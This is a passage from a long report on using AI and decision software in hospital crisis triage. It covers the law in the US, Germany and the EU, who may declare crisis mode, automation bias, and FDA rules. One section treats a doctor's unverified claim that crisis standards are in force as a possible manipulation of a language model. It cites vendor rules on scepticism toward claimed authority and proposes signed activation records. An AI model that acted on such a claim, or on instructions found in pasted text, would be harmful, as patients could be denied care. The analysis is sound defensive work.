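In the second design, the model only extracts facts from the notes, and a fixed program applies the rule. The program has no field for earlier visits, so they can't directly affect X's rank. It can also draw lots properly, and officials can change the policy by editing a few lines of code. Based on Wong's results, most of the gap between young women and men should have disappeared if a fixed rule had sent everyone with a severity rating of 7 or more to the emergency room.

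Extraction is the weak point. If the model gives X's kidneys 3 points instead of 2, the total rises to 8 and X drops to the second tier. If the model gets each of the six organ scores right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about one patient in nine will have at least one wrong score. The software should take laboratory values directly from the record where it can, and show a clinician the sentence each remaining fact came from. This kind of error can at least be detected, since anyone can compare the 3 points with the creatinine result.

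Bias can still affect how a model extracts facts that require judgement. A model asked whether a patient is likely to die within a year might answer differently if the notes mention heroin. For such questions, it could quote the relevant passages and leave the answer to the triage team. The hospital can also add stigmatising details to test records and check whether any extracted fact changes.

In the third design, staff enter the facts, the program applies the rule, and the model only explains the result. This is the safest design for allocation because the model cannot change anyone's priority. The model could save doctors time when they have to explain to several families why a patient did not get a ventilator, or it could put the program's output into plain language. But staff still have to enter the data, which they may not have time to do in a surge. A fluent explanation can also be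 false, for example if a patient loses a lottery and the model writes that a ventilator would not have helped. The model should receive the program's full record of the decision, and staff should check the draft against it. For common outcomes, a paragraph that people wrote and approved in advance may work just as well.

Nobody seems to have compared the three designs on the same patients. On present evidence, the second is best for ranking patients, because it uses the model's ability to read untidy notes and keeps the moral choices in a rule that people can inspect. The hospital could add explanations from the third design once staff have checked them. It could also run the first design in the background and have the triage team reread the chart whenever its ranking differs from the second's.

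## What the law allows a crisis tool to weigh

A patient's lawyer can examine any allocation rule that a hospital opens to inspection. As of December 2026, American law and the German constitution both let a crisis tool weigh a patient's chance of surviving the present illness, but neither lets it treat a disability in itself as a reason to give a patient lower priority. Age, long-term life expectancy and neighbourhood are more contested. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates how companies build triage systems and how hospitals use them, and leaves the choice of criteria to other laws.

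### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every American hospital does. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces Section 1557 and issued its current regulations in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024).

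The federal regulation 45 CFR 92.210 governs "patient care decision support tools". The law firm summary *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) says the term covers any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, including triage flowcharts. Another, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* (Manatt), gives crisis standards of care as an example. A hospital therefore has the same duties whether a nurse adds up SOFA points on a printed form or a program does it.

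The hospital must not discriminate through such a tool. Since 1 May 2025, it must also make continuing, reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It has to look for these inputs inside combined scores too, such as the point for age in CURB-65, which the Colorado mortality model uses. HHS does not prescribe particular safeguards or require hospitals to obtain a developer's training data, but a hospital that has reason to suspect a problem should check public sources or ask the developer.

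When HHS investigates a complaint, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, what the developer disclosed, whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, and whether it used the tool as the developer intended. If a company sells a risk score for finding patients who need more care, and a triage team uses it to decide who goes without, the hospital could not cite the intended use in its defence and would need good evidence from its own tests.

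In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a June 2026 notice. Section 92.210 is not among them, and HHS confirmed that the other provisions "remain in force".

### Disability: the 2020 settlements and the 2024 rule

In spring 2020, disability organisations complained to HHS about several states' triage plans. The states changed their plans and HHS closed the cases without a court ruling. The settlements therefore show what the regulator objected to, but a judge might have decided differently.

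| State | Settlement in 2020 | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama | 8 April | Withdrew criteria from 2010 that could deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disability or dementia; agreed not to use age cut-offs |
| Pennsylvania | 16 April | Ended automatic lower priority for particular disabilities; required an individual assessment of each patient |
| Tennessee | 26 June | Stopped counting a longer need for treatment against disabled or older patients; allowed adjustments to the severity score |
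| Utah | 20 August | Limited the forecast to short-term survival; ended exclusions by diagnosis |

HHS later put similar positions into regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule, 45 CFR 84.56, expressly covers the "allocation or withdrawal" of care. A hospital may not refuse or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because it believes the patient will be a burden on others or that a disabled person's life is worth less. If a disabled patient needs treatment for a separate condition, the hospital must offer what it would offer a similar patient without the disability. It may still refuse treatment that it reasonably judges, on good evidence, to be clinically inappropriate for that patient.

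The next section, 84.57, prohibits hospitals from denying care based on a tool that gives less value to extending a patient's life because of a disability. A hospital could not, for example, deny care using a program that counts each year of a wheelchair user's life as 0.6 of a year. If that patient would live another 10 years, the program would count 6 and rank them below someone without a disability who would live another 7.

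The explanatory notes in HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) apply these rules to crisis standards of care. The rules cover planning as well as use, so a hospital cannot keep an unlawful crisis mode in its software and plan to fix it when a crisis comes. A plan may exclude everyone with a given disability only if treatment would be futile for all of them. For example, HHS says that denying ventilators to everyone with Down's syndrome would generally be unlawful. An underlying condition may affect a patient's priority for other treatment only if it is severe enough to stop the treatment working or to prevent the patient from surviving until discharge "or shortly thereafter".

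HHS also agrees that it can be unlawful to give disabled patients lower priority because they may need more of a resource. This conflicts with the earlier argument for comparing patients by how much they gain per day on a ventilator. Suppose a ventilator would raise each of two patients' chances of survival by 50 percentage points, but one needs it for ten days because of a disability and the other for five. When the queue is long, treating only five-day patients would save twice as many people per ventilator. A hospital that ranked patients this way might save more lives and still break the law. HHS wrote that this "can" be a violation, which leaves open whether saving more lives would be a defence.

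The explanatory notes carry less legal weight than the regulations. In April 2025, HHS announced that a passage on gender dysphoria in the notes did not have the force of law, according to DREDF, a disability-rights organisation. By the same reasoning, a patient who challenged a crisis plan would have to rely on the regulations and could use the notes only to help interpret them.

Sections 84.56 and 84.57 remained in force after two changes in autumn 2026. Five states had asked a federal court in Texas to strike down the whole 2024 rule. In Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the two sides instead asked the judge to remove only the provisions on serving disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. The judge agreed on 23 September and dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states could bring those claims again.

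Then, on 30 October, HHS issued a rule that gender dysphoria is not a disability under Section 504 unless it results from a physical impairment. HHS (2025) had proposed this as a change to section 84.4(g), which concerns who counts as disabled. The rule reduces the number of people who can rely on section 84.56 but does not change what that section forbids. DREDF (2026) objects that an agency cannot change the statute, and says that 26 of 31 court decisions since 2013 have held that the law does not automatically exclude gender dysphoria.

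### Race and the end of disparate-impact liability

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, federal agencies' regulations also banned disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group without naming it or intending to harm it. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this ban from its own regulations in December 2025. HHS did the same on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect.

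The change matters for a score like SOFA, which does not use race but gave Black patients lower priority in some simulations. Under the old regulations, HHS did not have to prove intent to discriminate before it could require a hospital to justify such a score. Patients could not bring that claim themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that they now have effectively no remedy under Title VI for this kind of harm.

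Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and HHS will consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence for it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Suppose a hospital tests its rule, finds that Black patients would receive fewer ventilators, and adopts the rule anyway because it saves the most lives. Under that test, the finding alone would probably not prove intent. If the hospital instead chose a less accurate rule because it excluded more Black patients, that would be intentional discrimination.

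The change's effect on Section 1557 is less clear. LeadingAge notes that HHS amended only its Title VI regulations, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a court might read Section 1557 more narrowly too. Disabled people still have wider protection, because hospitals may not use criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. A score could therefore be unlawful because of its effect on disabled patients, even though an equally large effect on Black patients would not violate Title VI.

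The change also affects attempts to correct a score. HHS deleted a provision that had allowed special consideration of race to reach groups that a programme served inadequately. Replacing creatinine with cystatin C would still be a fairly safe correction, because every patient would take the same test. Adjusting kidney points by race would be much riskier, because two patients with the same result could get different priority because of their race. Li and colleagues' learned rule has the same problem, since it keeps running totals of patients by race that can affect who gets the next ventilator.

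### Germany's rulings

Germany had no statute on triage when the pandemic began. Doctors had recommendations from medical societies, which treated frailty and other severe illnesses as signs that treatment had a poor chance of success. A group of disabled people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected.

On 16 December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people in triage and had to act without delay. The constitution says that nobody may be disadvantaged because of disability. The judges accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, but worried that doctors under pressure might wrongly assume that a disabled patient had a worse chance, or might confuse survival with quality of life. They let parliament choose the remedy, which could be a set of criteria or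 a procedure such as requiring a second doctor's agreement.

Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, in force from 14 December 2022. It applied when an infectious disease had caused a shortage of intensive care, and allowed doctors to allocate treatment only by "current and short-term" probability of survival. They could consider other illnesses only if these greatly reduced that probability. The statute ruled out age, disability, frailty, quality of life and long-term life expectancy as criteria in their own right. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. Doctors could not reallocate intensive care from a patient who still needed and wanted it.

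Emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the statute, objecting among other things to its ban on reallocation. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the court declared the triage rules void. It held that they restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. The federal parliament may legislate to contain infectious diseases, but these rules dealt only with the consequences of a pandemic.

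The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable, and it left in place the constitutional duty to protect disabled people. A company that sells triage software across Germany therefore should not assume that everything the void statute prohibited is now lawful. Because the 16 German states are now mainly responsible for legislating, the company should also make the software's triage rule easy to change from state to state.

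### Triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. The phrase clearly covers a learned model that ranks people arriving at an emergency department. Whether it covers one that allocates ventilators among patients already in hospital is less certain, though a cautious hospital would assume it does.

The Act is narrower than the American rule in one respect, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple SOFA calculator would probably fall outside the Act. The Colorado mortality model would count as AI. A language model that extracts facts for a fixed rule is harder to classify. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks from its high-risk category, but not if the system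 profiles people, which can include evaluating their health from personal data. The design recommended earlier, in which a model reads the notes and a program applies the rule, may therefore still be high-risk.

Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, and make the system log its operation. They must also provide clear instructions, test the system's accuracy and robustness, and design it so that a person can override it. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell patients when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones providing public services, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

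These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives hospitals more time to prepare their records and tests, but it does not suspend national discrimination law.

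### Applying the rules to five inputs

The AI Act does not ban any of the five inputs below from triage, so the table covers only American and German law.

| Input | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOFA score | Allowed, with adjustments for disability | Allowed as evidence of short-term survival |
| Age | Cut-offs very risky; arguable as a predictor of survival | Void statute banned it as a separate criterion; now unsettled |
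| Long-term life expectancy | Unlawful in HHS's view if a disability shortens it | Void statute banned it; still risky if it disadvantages disabled people |
| Disability diagnosis | Only if it affects the treatment or short-term survival | Only if it affects survival of the current illness |
| Neighbourhood disadvantage | Probably allowed, unless it stands in for race | Void statute left no room for it; now unsettled |

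The SOFA score needs adjusting for some patients with disabilities because its consciousness test relies on speech and movement. Suppose a patient with cerebral palsy is fully alert but normally makes sounds rather than words and cannot move on command. They could score 11 out of 15 on the test, which adds 2 SOFA points. If their other organs score 6, the total is 8, which puts them in the second tier under New York's rule. Without the 2 points, they would be in the first. HHS names cerebral palsy and autism as conditions that may require such an adjustment. The software therefore needs a field where someone can enter the patient's usual condition, and it must be filled in for the adjustment to be made.

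Age is the hardest of the five. Regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 allow a federally funded programme to use age if it meets four conditions:

1. Age stands in for some other characteristic.
2. The programme needs to measure that characteristic in order to work normally or meet a legal objective.
3. Age is a reasonable measure of it.
4. Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

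A hospital could argue that age in a survival score meets all four. Adding age improved SOFA's forecasts in Hermsen and colleagues' study, and nobody can measure survival in advance. A critic could reply that doctors can assess the heart disease or weakness that makes older patients more likely to die. Giving priority to the young because they have had less of life, as the Pittsburgh model's tiebreaker does, is much harder to defend, since age is then the reason for the choice rather than a stand-in for something else.

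HHS argues that long-term life expectancy is unlikely to be necessary for managing a temporary shortage, because the further ahead a doctor forecasts survival, the less the forecast depends on the treatment. Under HHS's interpretation, Maryland's 2022 rule, which limits forecasts to survival until discharge, is fairly safe. The one-year limits in Massachusetts and Pittsburgh are more doubtful, because HHS has not defined "shortly thereafter" and a year may be too long to qualify.

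A disability diagnosis can also enter a model through a combined index, such as the Charlson index in the Colorado model, which gives points for dementia and paralysis. These points may improve predictions across thousands of patients without showing that paralysis makes a particular patient less likely to survive pneumonia. HHS wants forecasts tied to the illness that brought the patient to hospital. A hospital using the index should remove those points and measure the loss of accuracy.

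Neighbourhood disadvantage is easier to defend than race because federal civil-rights law does not protect people from different treatment based on income or address alone. But the reason a hospital gives for using it could still weaken its defence. The University of Pittsburgh adopted its index partly because using patients' own race would face legal barriers, and an opponent could cite that as evidence that the index was a substitute for race. A hospital would have a stronger defence if it could show that poverty worsens the severity scores of patients of every race, and by how much. That evidence would also help it decide whether one point is the right correction.

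## Who should authorise the switch to crisis mode, and who ends it

Even a lawful allocation rule does harm if a hospital starts using it too early or forgets to stop. Moving to crisis mode involves four decisions: choosing the allocation rule, declaring that it applies, changing the software, and applying the rule to a patient. These decisions need different knowledge and authority, so no one person or company should make them all.

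### Four decisions

The argument for letting a legislature or health department choose the rule is that it answers to voters and can set one rule for every hospital. James Hodge, a public health lawyer, told a workshop recorded by the National Academies that hospitals in one city using entirely different protocols in the same crisis were the opposite of crisis standards. But a hospital's triage committee knows its own patients better. Erin Talati Paquette, a paediatrician, pointed out that criteria for ventilating adults do not transfer easily to small children.

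Developers know what their software can calculate, and they end up making the choices a plan leaves open, as Li and colleagues did when they set the weights in their reward function. Developers have no public mandate, though. Bedside clinicians know the most about the illness, but if each decided separately, there would be no common rule. The ethicist Govind Persad told the workshop that some of the most troubling stories of bias came from places with no standard.

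Colorado consulted the public, who have to live with the result, in the middle of the pandemic. By the end of March 2020, state officials were meeting weekly with community leaders, and many of the communities feared that the guidelines would discriminate against them. Gina Febbraro, who helped run the process, said that the rush ruled out some good practices and that it was hard to trace bias in the research and algorithms behind the plan. Consultation also has limits because a majority may favour a rule that disability law forbids. A health department should probably adopt the rule in ordinary times, after consultation and under powers from the legislature. Hospital committees can then fill gaps, such as rules for children, and developers can submit for approval every choice they had to make.

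Declaring that the rule applies is a more local decision. A hospital's managers learn of a shortage first, and it may involve only one drug. But state officials are more likely to know whether another hospital has room. Doug White, of White and Lo, argued that hospitals should share out patients before any hospital moves to crisis care. He pointed out that poorly funded hospitals in disadvantaged areas often run out first, while a hospital across town may still have beds.

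The hospital should authorise the switch to crisis mode within limits that the state has published, and the state should confirm the decision after looking for beds elsewhere. Software could declare a crisis automatically from bed counts, which would be fast, but a wrong count could start rationing. Bedside clinicians need someone to call when they notice shortages that the counts miss. They should not be able to declare a crisis alone, because a doctor with that power could set aside the usual duty to their own patient. The public cannot deliberate quickly enough to make the decision itself, but it can debate the trigger in advance.

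The developer or the hospital's technical staff have to build and test the software change, but they should not decide when to use it. A company that could switch crisis mode on remotely might do so for every customer in a state, including hospitals with ventilators to spare. A health department could publish a set of test patients with the correct ranking, so all hospitals check their software against the same answers. Clinicians should not be able to edit the settings, but any of them should be able to report a wrong ranking and get the program paused. If the hospital publishes the settings, disability groups and other outsiders can look for errors too.

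### How declarations worked in COVID-19

In the states whose officials spoke at the workshops, a declaration allowed hospitals to use crisis standards but did not require them to. Febbraro said that a declaration by Colorado would not have bound its hospitals, which surprised members of the public who expected the state to enforce it. New Mexico declared crisis standards in October 2021, partly so that staff could work outside their usual roles, and issued an order that let each hospital make its own declaration. Software should therefore not start ranking patients just because a state has declared a crisis. The signal it receives has to specify the hospital, the scarce resource and the rule.

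Many officials avoided declaring crisis conditions. Valerie Gutmann Koch, a specialist in health law, said the subject had become so political that some leaders would not admit such conditions existed. Elizabeth Chuang, who planned for triage at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, described the effect on hospitals at another workshop recorded by the National Academies. Her team interviewed planners across the country and found that in states whose governments supported triage planning, hospital leaders were more willing to take part and staff could rehearse. Elsewhere, hospitals did not know whether the state would back their protocols, and they feared that a leak to the press would make them look bad.

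Montefiore would have struggled to carry out a declaration anyway. In the first weeks, staff could not get automatic SOFA scores for patients with failing lungs, so they calculated hundreds by hand. They had no reliable count of the ventilators in use across the hospital system. The support staff who might have set up triage were busy tripling the number of intensive-care beds.

Officials also had good reason to delay declaring a crisis, because a hospital may still find more capacity. Chris Emory, a New Mexico health official, said that some facilities there stretched to 150 per cent of their licensed capacity, and that one call centre spread patients across the state. But Cynda Rushton, a nursing professor, wondered whether the threshold for declaring a crisis was too high, since an earlier declaration might have preserved supplies and staff. Officials can meet both concerns by declaring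 early to free up staff and save supplies, but allowing clinicians to rank patients only when a particular resource is about to run out.

### What the liability shields covered

A doctor who withholds a ventilator under a crisis rule may fear a lawsuit from the patient's family. According to Koch, at least 37 states gave health workers some immunity during the pandemic. The federal PREP Act also protects people from liability when they use approved drugs and equipment against a declared health threat. In December 2020, HHS added that this protection can cover withholding a scarce treatment from one person to give it to another.

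Hodge said that emergency immunity laws generally protect against claims of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, but not claims of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Some apply only to certain jobs or claims, or end with the emergency. A state's immunity law can't block a federal discrimination claim. Whether a law that protects clinicians would also protect the company that wrote the ranking software depends on the law's wording.

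If immunity depends on a formal declaration, a hospital that avoids one leaves its doctors with less protection. The clinicians in Butler and colleagues' study who chose patients for dialysis without any move to crisis care may have been in this position. They would still have had a defence, because the legal standard of care takes account of circumstances such as a lack of resources. White, however, warned against making immunity so broad that patients lose legitimate malpractice claims. Jennifer Piatt, a public health lawyer, expected protection to make clinicians more willing to help in an emergency, but doubted it would make hospitals more likely to use crisis standards.

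### A triage team or a colleague on call

Plans usually give decisions about individual patients to a triage team. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care Brief* (2022) recommends that hospitals also keep an experienced colleague on call for the smaller rationing decisions that bedside doctors would otherwise make alone.

| | Triage team | On-call consultant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical question | Who gets or keeps a ventilator | How to share out dialysis or a scarce drug |
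| Who decides | The team | The bedside doctor and the consultant together |
| How often | Very rarely | Whenever a serious rationing decision falls outside usual practice and hospital policy |
| Record | Formal procedure and documentation | A note in the patient's record and a report to managers at least daily |

The doctor calls the consultant, and they agree on first steps. The consultant then asks specialists or the hospital's emergency managers whether anyone has more supplies, and the doctor and consultant choose the fairest option available. If the hospital already has a policy for the resource, the doctor can follow it without calling. The brief also advises a call before limiting treatment because of how much of a resource it would use. Since 2024, the consultant has had to consider HHS's view that limiting treatment for this reason can discriminate against disabled patients.

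A triage team is more independent than an on-call consultant and can compare all the candidates. But it needs senior staff when they are needed on every ward, and clinicians in Chuang's focus groups worried that it would interfere with their duty to their own patients. An on-call consultant is quicker and better suited to shortages that build up gradually, but the conversation starts from one patient, and nobody in it represents the other patients. Chuang thought her hospital had missed a chance to use a formal team to allocate dialysis hours and high-flow oxygen, which were the resources actually in short supply.

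Decision support software can serve both arrangements. For an on-call consultation, it should display the hospital's policy, the remaining stock and the possible substitutes, but no ranking of patients. It can also count the calls. Five calls about dialysis in a week would suggest that the hospital needs a dialysis rule, even if no ventilator count has reached a trigger.

### Whether people correct the software

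Human review protects patients only if the reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong. Doctors often disagree with routine warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Clinicians are more likely to follow bad advice when the judgement is difficult. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked 457 clinicians to find the causes of sudden respiratory failure in written cases. They were right 73 per cent of the time unaided and about 62 per cent with a deliberately biased model. Explaining the model's output to them did not help significantly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave radiologists advice that supposedly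 came from an AI. When the advice was right, both inexperienced and the most experienced radiologists rated roughly 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced and 45 per cent for the most experienced.

Reviewers whose job is to check refusals can do much better. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment before the insurer agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84 per cent. The clinicians therefore approved 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). But they were not choosing between two patients at night, and approving a request took nothing away from anyone else.

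A hospital can use its override rate as a warning sign. Suppose the program's ranking is wrong in 5 per cent of decisions and the triage team catches half of those errors. The chance of no overrides in 200 decisions would be 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A team that never overrides the program is therefore probably deferring to it, unless the program is much more accurate than assumed here. Too many overrides are also a problem, because a team that makes exceptions for patients it finds sympathetic brings back the favouritism the rule was meant to prevent. Each override therefore needs a written reason, and someone outside the team should check which patients benefit.

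### When crisis software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. By law, decision support software is not a device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision rather than directing it, and lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not bind courts or companies, the FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review.

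| Change for a crisis | Likely status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New default in an order set | Not a device | The FDA lists order sets that follow clinical guidelines |
| Alert about a scarce drug, with alternatives | Not a device | The FDA lists similar alerts about changes to a hospital's drug list |
| Sepsis alarm with a new threshold | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Risk of death in hospital from near-real-time measurements | Device if it guides immediate escalation of care | The FDA gives this example |
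| Ranking of patients for a ventilator | Probably a device | It steers an urgent decision, though the FDA gives no such example |

The first row is less certain if the new default departs from the usual guidelines. The last row is also open to argument, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists of treatments for one patient, but its examples do not include a list of patients competing for one treatment. A triage team that meets each morning with the full scores may have time to check them, but a doctor with two patients who can't breathe does not.

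It is also unsettled how the FDA should treat a model that a hospital builds for itself, as UCHealth did in Colorado. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to assess and monitor devices based on generative AI, which would include some language-model assistants.

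A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get some changes approved in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the company can then make each covered change to its AI software without a new application. Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists the three required parts. For a sepsis alert that a company expects to adjust in a surge, they might look like this:

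- The description of modifications says that the alert threshold may move from 6 to any value up to 12.
- The modification protocol says that staff will first test the new threshold on 500 recent patients, and will use it only if the alert still catches at least 70 per cent of sepsis cases.
- The impact assessment compares the cases that nurses would miss with the false alarms they would avoid.

Such a plan could also cover recalibration, or retraining on patients with a new disease. But the changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not easily turn a warning system into an allocation system. Warning a doctor that a patient is getting worse is a different use from advising which of two patients goes without a ventilator.

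A developer could still get a crisis mode approved in advance by including allocation in the device's original application, so that switching it on would use a function the FDA had already reviewed. No public example of this seems to exist. The developer would have to show, without a trial to draw on, that the ranking works among the patients who would compete for the resource. FDA clearance would not settle whether the allocation rule is fair, so the state would still have to approve the rule separately.

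The agency can also authorise products quickly during an emergency, as it did in June 2020 for CLEW Medical's software, which predicts which intensive-care patients will develop respiratory failure or unstable circulation. That software warned about individual patients rather than ranking them. If a company waited for an emergency to seek authorisation for software that ranks patients, the public would have no chance to scrutinise it beforehand.

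### The end of model cards

Hospitals may lose one source of information about the tools they would have to adapt. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to give users a list of 31 facts, often called a model card, about each predictive tool the software offers. The list includes who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, proposed ending this requirement.

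The final rule, known as HTI-5, does so from 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it keeps in full the plan to end model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

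ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the change. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software.

The critics' point is especially strong for crisis use. A committee deciding whether to rank patients by a mortality model needs to know which patients it was trained on, even if a busy doctor does not. The hospital still has a legal duty to look for inputs such as age and disability in its tools, but it will now depend more on what the developer chooses to disclose. It can protect itself by writing the 31 items into its purchase contract, along with a right to test the model on its own patients and to receive new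 information after each update.

### A prompt that says a crisis has been declared

A doctor may tell a general-purpose language model that crisis standards are in force and ask which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The model cannot check conditions on the ward, and the doctor may be right, taking part in a drill, or mistaken about the supply, as a clinician was in Hick and colleagues' account.

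The earlier example of the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old gives a rough idea of how sure the model should be. Under a rule that saves the most lives, the ventilator goes to the 70-year-old, which saves 0.05 more lives on average than a coin toss. That is roughly the loss if the crisis is real and the model refuses to rank. If there is really a second ventilator and the doctor follows the ranking, the 30-year-old needlessly loses a 50 per cent chance of survival. With p as the probability that the claim is true, believing it is better only if

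p × 0.05 > (1 − p) × 0.5

which requires p to be above about 0.91. The threshold would be lower if the ranking made a bigger difference or if the doctor was likely to discover the second ventilator in time.

The model should also distinguish a shortage from a declared crisis. A doctor can see that only one dialysis machine is free, so the model should usually accept this and help find substitutes, a transfer or the on-call consultant. But the crisis rule is in force only if someone with authority has declared it, which the hospital can confirm.

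A signed electronic record conveys that decision better than a sentence in a prompt. The hospital keeps this short record, which lists the scarce resource, the version of the rule, the start and end times, and who approved it. The approvers add a digital signature, a code that only someone with their secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the record. Before each use, the software checks that the signature matches and the end time has not passed, and only then loads the crisis rule and tells the model about it. The signature shows whose key was used but not that the shortage is real, and someone who stole a key could sign a false record. The method also fails if the network goes down, so staff need a printed copy of the rule and a phone number.

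Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, supports a similar approach. It tells Claude to trust the business that deploys it more than an individual user, and to scrutinise requests to loosen its usual behaviour more than requests to be more careful. One of its examples allows more latitude on maximum drug doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but notes that people can pretend to be one. It also tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave no authority by default to instructions inside attached files and quoted text, so an emailed declaration pasted into a chat would have counted as information, not as an order.

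Neither approach solves the problem for the hospital, because a model receives even the deploying business's instructions as text and cannot check a signature by itself. Without a confirmed signal, the model can still explain the published plan and help the doctor calculate a score. It should tell the doctor that it cannot confirm whether the rule is in force, and that the usual standard of care applies until the doctor has checked. A model that can place orders or change settings should not do either based only on someone's claim that the rule is in force.

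### One hospital, from trigger to return

Suppose a hospital has 50 ventilators, and 46 are in use on Monday morning. The staff expect that within a day nine new patients will need one and three current patients will come off theirs, so the hospital would need 52.

| Time | Ventilators needed | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 08:00 | 52 | The software reports that the forecast has passed the trigger, and a manager checks the count on the wards |
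| Monday 09:00 | 51 | The regional call centre finds a place for one patient elsewhere but no spare ventilator |
| Monday 11:00 | 51 | The hospital's emergency manager and chief medical officer sign the activation, for ventilators only, and notify the state |
| Monday 12:00 | 51 | Staff run the test patients and switch crisis mode on for 24 hours |
| Tuesday 12:00 | 51 | Both officers renew it |
| Wednesday 12:00 | 48 | They renew it for one more day in case demand rises again, but nobody goes without |
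| Thursday 12:00 | 46 | They let it expire |

The software starts the switch to crisis mode but can't complete it. Two people sign because one person alone may be under pressure from a full ward or from a chief executive who wants to avoid bad publicity. The state's duty officer must confirm or cancel the switch by Monday evening, and cancels it if another hospital has ventilators to lend.

At noon on Monday, every screen that displays the ranking also shows which rule is in force and when it ends. Ward staff get a message and a phone call, since some will not be looking at a screen. The hospital posts a notice on its website. Doctors tell patients and families on admission that ventilation may be a time-limited trial, so that families don't first learn about the rule when it goes against them.

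That evening, one ventilator is free and two patients need it. The program gives one of them a SOFA score of 7 and the other 8, so under New York's rule the first should get the ventilator. Before anyone connects it, a second clinician recalculates both scores while nurses help the patients to breathe by hand. The score of 8 was calculated with a creatinine result from before that patient's latest dialysis, and the correct score is 7. Both patients are now in the top tier, so the program draws lots.

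This check serves as a fast appeal, which is needed because correcting the mistake later would mean taking the ventilator from someone. There is more time when the team proposes to withdraw a ventilator, so the patient should keep it until an independent committee, like the one in the Pittsburgh policy, has heard the family's appeal. The delay protects the patient from an irreversible error but puts the person waiting for the ventilator at some risk, so the committee should decide within hours.

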